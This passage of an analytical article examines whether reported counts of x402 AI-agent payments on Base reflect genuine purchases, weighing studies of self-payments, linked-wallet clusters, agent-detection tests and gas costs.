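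Some of the deposits may also come from the seller. A seller can use one of its wallets to pay another for a service and then send the money back. With $20, it could make 2,000 payments of 1 cent, return the $20 to the paying wallet and start again. That wallet would look like a loyal customer's, with a quick first purchase and regular refills, but no outside customer would have bought anything.

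The effect on the measure would depend on what Chainalysis counts as a deposit. If any incoming transfer qualifies, every payment a wallet makes to itself would count as a refill. So would every sale by an agent that buys data and sells forecasts, even if its developer never added money.

### Who the users are

Chainalysis's June 2026 analysis of x402 on Base gives some idea of who owned these wallets. Crowdfund Insider reports three differences from other users of Base:

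- x402 wallets held 26 different tokens on average, compared with 4.
- About 12 times as much money flowed into them.
- They were 197 days old on average, compared with 423 days.

An agent that buys weather forecasts needs only USDC. The wallets hold an average of 26 tokens, which looks more like the holdings of people who trade new coins. Everyone who minted PING acquired at least one token besides USDC by doing so. Owners may not have chosen all of their tokens, because anyone can send unwanted tokens to a public address, and busy wallets attract more of them.

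The average could also be high even if most of the wallets belong to agents. If 90 wallets hold only USDC and 10 traders' wallets hold 251 different tokens each, the average is 26. A median would show whether the typical x402 wallet holds about as many tokens as an agent's wallet or a trader's.

Crowdfund Insider interprets the large inflows as deliberate funding to keep activity going. But traders also move large sums through their wallets, and an operator that sends the same $20 in a circle 100 times creates $2,000 of inflows. The inflows would be better evidence of AI agent activity if most of the money then went to x402 sellers.

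Crowdfund Insider takes the lower average age as a sign that x402 may be attracting newcomers to Base, but a new wallet may belong to an experienced user. The average of 197 days is also high for wallets created for agents that start work within minutes. If Chainalysis measured age at the end of March 2026, a wallet of average age was created in mid-September 2025, before x402 use took off.

The June profile points to people who already used cryptocurrency, and Crowdfund Insider says they still dominated x402. The profile may not describe the later wallets behind the 18-minute median. If those wallets belong mainly to agents, they should be newer and hold far fewer tokens than the June wallets.

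Weekly retention (the share of wallets still active a week later) may have risen because users found x402 more useful, but it also rises when casual users leave. Suppose 900 speculators and 100 regular users pay in one week, and 10% of the speculators and 80% of the regular users pay again the next week. Retention is 17%. If the number of speculators later falls to 100 and the number of regular users stays the same, retention rises to 45%, although neither group returns at a higher rate.

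### Data that would separate the explanations

Chainalysis could test whether the mix of wallets changed by grouping them by what they had done before their first x402 payment. If wallets with no earlier activity also took weeks to pay in late 2025 and now take minutes, developers have become quicker to put agents to work. If such wallets always paid within minutes but became more common, the median fell because the mix changed. Using the same 30-day observation period for every quarter would remove the problem of slow wallets that have not yet paid.

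To let readers check its interpretation of repeat funding, Chainalysis would need to publish its definition of a qualifying wallet, the number of wallets in each quarter, and the size and origin of the deposits. Deposits from an exchange or a developer's main wallet would fit that interpretation, while deposits from an address that the wallet had just paid would suggest that an operator was funding its own purchases.

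Repeat purchases from the same seller would be better evidence of continuing work than repeat deposits. *x402-recon*, a program that analyses a seller's x402 income on Base, separates returning customers from those who tried the service once. In an example from its documentation, the search service Exa's address received 5,349 payments worth $34.30 from 140 wallets between 28 July and 27 August 2026, an average of 38 payments and about 25 cents per wallet. That average could come from 140 regular customers or from a few very active ones, so the number of wallets that returned week after week would be more informative.

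Outside researchers could do much of this work. Allium's x402 data list the buyer's, seller's and facilitator's addresses for each transfer, and the deposits are on Base's public ledger. Researchers would still need records from the developers or the companies that supply the wallets to tell AI agents from scripts.

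## How much of the activity is agents buying from independent sellers

A payment in the Chainalysis count is an agent buying from an independent seller only if an AI agent decides to pay, the seller is independent of the payer, and the seller delivers something. Any of these conditions can fail. A script can buy a real forecast from an independent company with no AI agent involved. If the coffee developer sets up a practice data server and lets the agent buy from it, an agent makes the payments but the developer keeps all the money. An agent can also pay an independent seller and get nothing.

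Ling and colleagues examined whether sellers are independent of their payers, while Hodge estimated how much of the spending comes from AI agents. There is very little data on whether sellers deliver what buyers pay for. One exception is data from the Coinbase checkout contract for online shops, which holds the buyer's money until the seller collects it. Bitquery found that sellers collected 168,413 payments through it in August 2026 and refunded 70. This suggests that most buyers got what they ordered, but these were shop purchases averaging about $41, and nobody has comparable data for 1-cent forecasts.

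### How to tell a customer from a linked wallet

Investigators of fake trading on crypto exchanges look for signs such as automation, round-the-clock activity and identical amounts. Ling and colleagues point out that these signs help little with x402, because genuine agents show them too. The coffee agent might buy the same 1-cent forecast at the same minute every day. Shared funding is also weak evidence, since a company that supplies agent wallets may fund all its customers' wallets from one account.

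Ling and colleagues therefore looked at where the money went after each payment. Suppose the coffee developer puts $2 into each of ten wallets, and all ten buy forecasts from the weather service, which ends up with the $20. If the wallets instead pay the developer's own server, which sends the $20 back to the developer's main wallet, no outsider has received any money. In a normal x402 purchase, the seller doesn't return money to whoever funded the buyer.

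To apply this test to 136.7 million payments, they mapped the x402 payments together with the deposits that funded the paying wallets and the transfers out of the receiving ones. They then grouped wallets into clusters using two kinds of evidence:

- The wallets received their money from the same source, often in identical amounts, and that source funded almost nobody else.
- The wallets' addresses shared an unusual pattern, such as the same ending, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

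Exchanges and bridges did not count as a shared source, so two strangers who both bought USDC on Binance would not fall in the same cluster.

### Fictitious, internal and unattributed payments

Ling and colleagues put every payment on Base between September 2025 and June 2026 into one of three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Payments | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
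| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or all the money stayed in one cluster | 29.0 million | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient were in the same cluster, but some money left it | 87.2 million | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | No link found between payer and recipient | 20.5 million | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.1% |

The classes do not overlap, so 84.98% of the payments were either fictitious or internal.

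Wallets paying themselves made 27.5 million of the fictitious payments, nearly all from the three wallets active in November 2025. The other 1.5 million or so came from four closed clusters. The receiving addresses in those clusters handled $779,489, and none of it went to an outsider.

A cluster counted as internal if even one cent left it. The largest example is lnpay, whose 337 paying wallets each started with $40 or $50 from the same source. They made 31.6 million payments, averaging 1.3 cents, to lnpay's main receiving address. That address received $415,765 and returned 98.3% of it to the original source, which had started with $10,000, so most of the money had probably circulated many times.

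Two other clusters also kept nearly all their payments within the cluster. The one around t54 made 29.5 million payments, less than 1% of them to outsiders. The other, ainalyst, made 8.9 million payments internally and 1,139 to outsiders.

For most of the payments classed as internal, there is evidence beyond shared funding. Besides lnpay's returned money, Ling and colleagues found that 70% of t54's paying wallets made their first payment on the same day. In the ainalyst cluster, the receiving address funded a paying wallet and got the money back 16 seconds later. These three clusters made 51% of all the payments in the study.

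If every internal cluster without such extra evidence actually consisted of independent customers, the fictitious and internal share would fall from 85% to 72%. If only lnpay were wrongly classified, the share would fall from 85% to 62%. In both cases, most payments up to June would still have gone to the payer's own wallet or a linked one.

Ling and colleagues sometimes describe the whole 85% as operators paying their own addresses, but their method can't establish that. By their definition, the wallets in an internal cluster are linked but may have different owners.

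### Why the range for independent purchases is so wide

Ling and colleagues estimate that genuine, independent purchases on Base were worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure is 108 times the lower one because it includes uncertain payments, while the lower one excludes them.

The upper figure leaves out only fictitious payments:

$44.1 million − $23.9 million ≈ $20.3 million (from unrounded figures)

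The upper limit includes the $7.4 million that moved between linked wallets, in case some of it was real purchases by a company's customers. Without that money, the upper limit is $12.8 million, which is the better limit for payments that reached an independent seller.

The lower figure counts only unattributed payments to services listed in the Bazaar, Coinbase's directory. These services received about $13.3 million in total, but all except $187,861 came from the recipients themselves or from payers linked to them.

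The $20.1 million difference between the two figures therefore consists of $7.4 million paid between linked wallets and $12.6 million paid to addresses outside the Bazaar. Those addresses may belong to unlisted sellers, friends of the sender, or an operator whose wallets the clustering failed to link.

Even the lower figure is uncertain. A seller in the Bazaar could buy from itself using wallets funded through an exchange, and the method would not detect the link. Some independent purchases also don't involve an agent buying a service. For example, people who minted PING were paying someone else for a token, so their payments probably belong in the unattributed class.

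Coinbase could narrow the range considerably. Its facilitator submitted 86.9 million of the payments, worth $27.9 million, and its records of what buyers paid for could identify many of the sellers missing from the Bazaar.

Ling and colleagues also tried to judge the unattributed payers by their behaviour. Seven people looked at summaries of 500 wallets' activity and labelled each wallet organic, non-organic or ambiguous. The majority label was clear for 438 wallets, which the researchers used to train three statistical models. At least two of the three models flagged 87.8% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic.

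This result deserves little weight. In the labelled sample, each model caught only about 84% or 85% of the non-organic wallets. Even if none of the 457,400 payers were genuine, the models should have flagged only about that share, but they flagged more. The unattributed wallets must therefore differ from the sample, so the models' accuracy on the sample is a poor guide to their accuracy here. Ling and colleagues also acknowledge that the people who labelled the wallets may have mistaken real agents for fake traffic, and they leave the result out of their main estimates.

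### What it costs to inflate the count

Ling and colleagues estimated the gas cost from 39 payments sampled in June 2026. An average payment used 86,288 units of gas at 0.0098 gwei per unit, where a gwei is a billionth of an ether:

86,288 × 0.0098 gwei ≈ 846 gwei ≈ 0.00000085 ether

At about $3,075 per ether, this is 0.26 cents, which gives the total of $355,583 for all the payments.

The true cost was probably lower, because gas on Base was cheaper in November and December 2025, when most of the payments took place. A second estimate, based on 612 payments from across the period, puts the total at $142,996, or about 0.10 cents per payment. Bitquery's data for August 2026 show a similar amount per payment, with gas equal to about a fifth of the median payment of 0.6 cents. At 0.10 cents, gas would add about 10% to the price of a 1-cent forecast instead of 26%.

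The facilitator pays this gas, so inflating the count can cost an operator nothing. A wallet with one cent can pay it to itself a million times. The ledger would show a million payments totaling $10,000, and the facilitator would spend roughly $1,000 to $2,600 on gas.

An operator that uses several wallets needs more money to start with but gets most of it back. All but $6,917 of the money that reached lnpay's main address returned to its source. The $6,917 comes to about 0.02 cents for each of the 31.6 million payments, and lnpay may have spent it on something useful.

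Since January 2026, Coinbase's fee of a tenth of a cent per payment has made it more expensive for operators that use its facilitator to inflate the count. Adding 1% to the Chainalysis total would take about 1.4 million payments and cost about $1,400, which is still cheap for a company that wants to look popular.

Several groups could gain from a high count. x402scan ranks services by number of completed transactions, so an operator can climb the ranking by paying itself. Promoters of some crypto tokens cite the growth of x402, and the tokens' holders profit if that growth attracts buyers. Coinbase and Chainalysis also benefit when x402 looks widely used.

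There is no evidence that either company made the payments. Coinbase had a reason to stop them, because its facilitator submitted 64% of the payments in the study and had to pay their gas fees. Ling and colleagues don't say why any operator made its payments.

### How much of the spending looks like an agent's

Hodge started with TRM Labs' total of $52.7 million since May 2025 and removed wallets paying themselves, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. He considers the remaining $25.6 million likely commerce.

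He then used two tests to estimate how much of that money came from AI agents. To pass the looser test, a wallet had to pay through a facilitator, spend less than a dollar on average and pay varying amounts. The stricter test also required the wallet to do this for months and either appear in the ERC-8004 agent register or buy from more than one seller.

| Stage | Value | Share of the original $52.7 million |
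|---|---|---|
| All payments through known facilitators | $52.7 million | 100% |
| Likely commerce | $25.6 million | 49% |
| Passed the looser agent test | About $1.9 million | 3.6% |
| Passed the stricter agent test | About $154,000 | 0.3% |

Hodge concludes that most x402 volume does not come from agents. Volume here means money, so the conclusion does not directly apply to the 138 million payments that Chainalysis counted. If the payments that passed the looser test averaged 5 cents, there would be about 38 million of them, or 19% of all the payments in Hodge's data, even though they made up less than 4% of the money.

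Hodge's estimate of $5,000 to $11,000 a month in agent spending probably comes from the stricter test. The looser test would give an average of about $120,000 a month over 16 months.

The tests rely heavily on assuming that an agent tries different services and so pays different prices. If the coffee agent buys only the 1-cent forecast, Hodge's method classifies it as a script, a weakness he acknowledges. If it also buys 2-cent price series from another supplier and continues for several months, it passes both tests, but so would a script that buys the same two items on a schedule.

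The wallet that Bitquery found paying a single address about three times a second spent roughly $92,000 in 52 days. Its payments averaged about 0.7 cents, at 183,820 different prices. The varied prices would fit an agent paying for AI model use by length of text, but they would also fit a script that chooses random amounts. Hodge's filters would remove the wallet before either agent test because the receiving address had no other customer. If the wallet does belong to an agent, it alone spent several times Hodge's monthly estimate for all agents.

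The sellers Hodge could identify include financial services and speculative token mints, as well as services for agents and developers. His $25.6 million of likely commerce therefore includes more than the services an agent would need for its work.

Payment timing makes it even harder to tell how much of the activity is agents buying from independent sellers. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each wallet's payments followed a daily rhythm, with 0 meaning equally active at all hours. Among wallets with at least 50 payments, the median was 0.79 for buyers from advertised services that had no identified operator, compared with 0.12 for wallets in internal clusters and 0.08 for wallets that made fictitious payments.

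So buyers that look independent tend to be active at particular times of day, as people are. Some may be people who approve each purchase, but agents that start work when a user assigns a task would show the same pattern.

### How the filtered totals compare

Hodge removed about half of the money, as did Ling and colleagues, but they did not remove the same payments. Hodge did not check whether a seller's buyers shared a source of funds. With 337 paying wallets, lnpay would probably pass his ten-buyer minimum and count as likely commerce. An honest weather service with nine customers would fail that minimum, but Ling and colleagues would leave its sales in the unattributed class.

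Visa's filtered total of $15.0 million is close to the $12.8 million that Ling and colleagues could not link, although Visa's figure covers more blockchains and ends two months earlier.

The payment counts are much further apart. More than half of Visa's 109.6 million payments, or at least 55 million, took place on Base. Ling and colleagues found only 20.5 million unattributed payments there, even with two extra months of data. Visa's total must include at least 34 million payments that Ling and colleagues would class as fictitious or internal. The dollar totals can still be close because internal payments average only about 9 cents.

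The treatment of t54 may explain part of the difference. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that an Artemis specialist attributed the fall in payments in early 2026 mainly to a decline in infrastructure services, including one called x402secure.com. Ling and colleagues report that t54's receiving address appears in the Bazaar under a web address containing "x402-secure". If these are the same service, Artemis classifies as infrastructure what Ling and colleagues classify as transfers between linked wallets.

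Four Pillars (2026), a crypto research company, cites more favourable data from Artemis, in which the artificial share of x402 transactions fell from about 90% in the early days to between 20% and 30% around January 2026. The fall could be a real improvement, since the large November self-payments had ended. But if Artemis did not count t54 and lnpay as artificial, the lower share would partly reflect a narrower definition.

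Copper found that self-payments made up 44% of the value of x402 payments on Base and Solana, and put genuine settlement on Base at about $29 million. That figure is too high for Base alone. It equals Copper's starting total of $52 million minus 44%, so it probably still includes Solana.

The choice of data can affect the total more than the filter does. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares two figures for the same 30 days: $24 million in payments by AI agents, which Bloomberg reported using data from x402's own website, and about $3 million, which the data company Allium found on the blockchain. Removing wash trades reduced Allium's figure to about $1.6 million, according to Blockport's *AI Agent Payments Far Smaller Than Reported; Rails Gain Momentum*.

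### Innocent explanations for linked payments

A payment between linked wallets may be part of a real business. Suppose customers pay a company by card for AI services, and the company gives each customer's agent a wallet. Whenever an agent uses a service, it pays a cent from its wallet to the company's receiving address through x402, and the company later uses that money to refill the wallets. Ling and colleagues would class these payments as internal, even though each one is for a real customer's request.

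They accept this possibility but argue that such payments still don't show independent adoption, just as entries in a card processor's internal accounts are not extra sales. This is reasonable for the Chainalysis count, because the customer has made one purchase by card, however many entries the company then creates on Base.

Ling and colleagues note that some companies legitimately fund many agent wallets from one account, citing lnpay's own product page, which describes a payment gateway. One of these companies may be lnpay itself.

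But lnpay's wallets also received $1.26 million in x402 payments, 99.98% of it from one another, which internal billing does not easily explain. Customers' wallets would have little reason to pay each other so much unless their agents were trading among themselves. The payments also continued at an almost constant rate day and night, though this is weaker evidence because a service with customers in many time zones might show the same pattern.

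Load testing is another innocent explanation. The three wallets that paid themselves in November 2025 stopped almost simultaneously, which would fit the end of either a test or a publicity campaign, neither of which would involve anyone buying anything.

Some sellers appear to have real customers. a16z crypto mentions three companies that accept x402: Firecrawl, which collects data from web pages for 1 cent per query; Browserbase, which rents out browser sessions; and Freepik, which generates images. All three also accept cards, so they do not depend on x402 for their income. Copper names Virtuals Protocol, BlockRun and Cluster Protocol as registered services with regular use and no self-payments, though they could still be receiving payments from linked wallets.

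Bitquery's figures for sellers on Base suggest that a small group does steady business. It grouped sellers by their number of payments in July 2026 and checked which ones received another payment in August:

| Payments received in July | Sellers | Still receiving payments in August |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 79,301 | 4.6% |
| 10 to 99 | 985 | 71.1% |
| 100 to 999 | 261 | 91.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 95 | 96.8% |

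In Bitquery's table, about 1,000 of the 1,341 sellers with ten or more payments were still active the next month. Real businesses would stay active like this, but so would an operator's own receiving address. In the study by Ling and colleagues, wallets in fictitious and internal clusters stayed active longer than the customers of advertised services. The table therefore indicates roughly how many sellers could have regular customers, but it doesn't show how many do.

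### Whether Chainalysis filtered its count

Neither Grigera Naón nor Ishtiaque mentions Chainalysis removing self-payments or payments between linked wallets from its total. Chainalysis may have removed self-payments, which could explain why its total is so close to the June count by Ling and colleagues. It knew about them, because its June analysis tracked wallets that started with a self-payment.

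Chainalysis almost certainly did not remove payments between linked wallets as thoroughly as Ling and colleagues did. Their method leaves 20.5 million payments on Base by 23 June. To get from there to 138.5 million by the end of September, Base would have needed:

(138.5 million − 20.5 million) ÷ 99 days ≈ 1.2 million unlinked payments a day

Bitquery counted only about 313,000 authorised transfers a day on Base in August, including those between linked wallets.

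Chainalysis, Coinbase and the x402 Foundation do not appear to have publicly responded to the findings of Ling and colleagues or of Hodge. The two studies came out in July and September 2026, before the October report.
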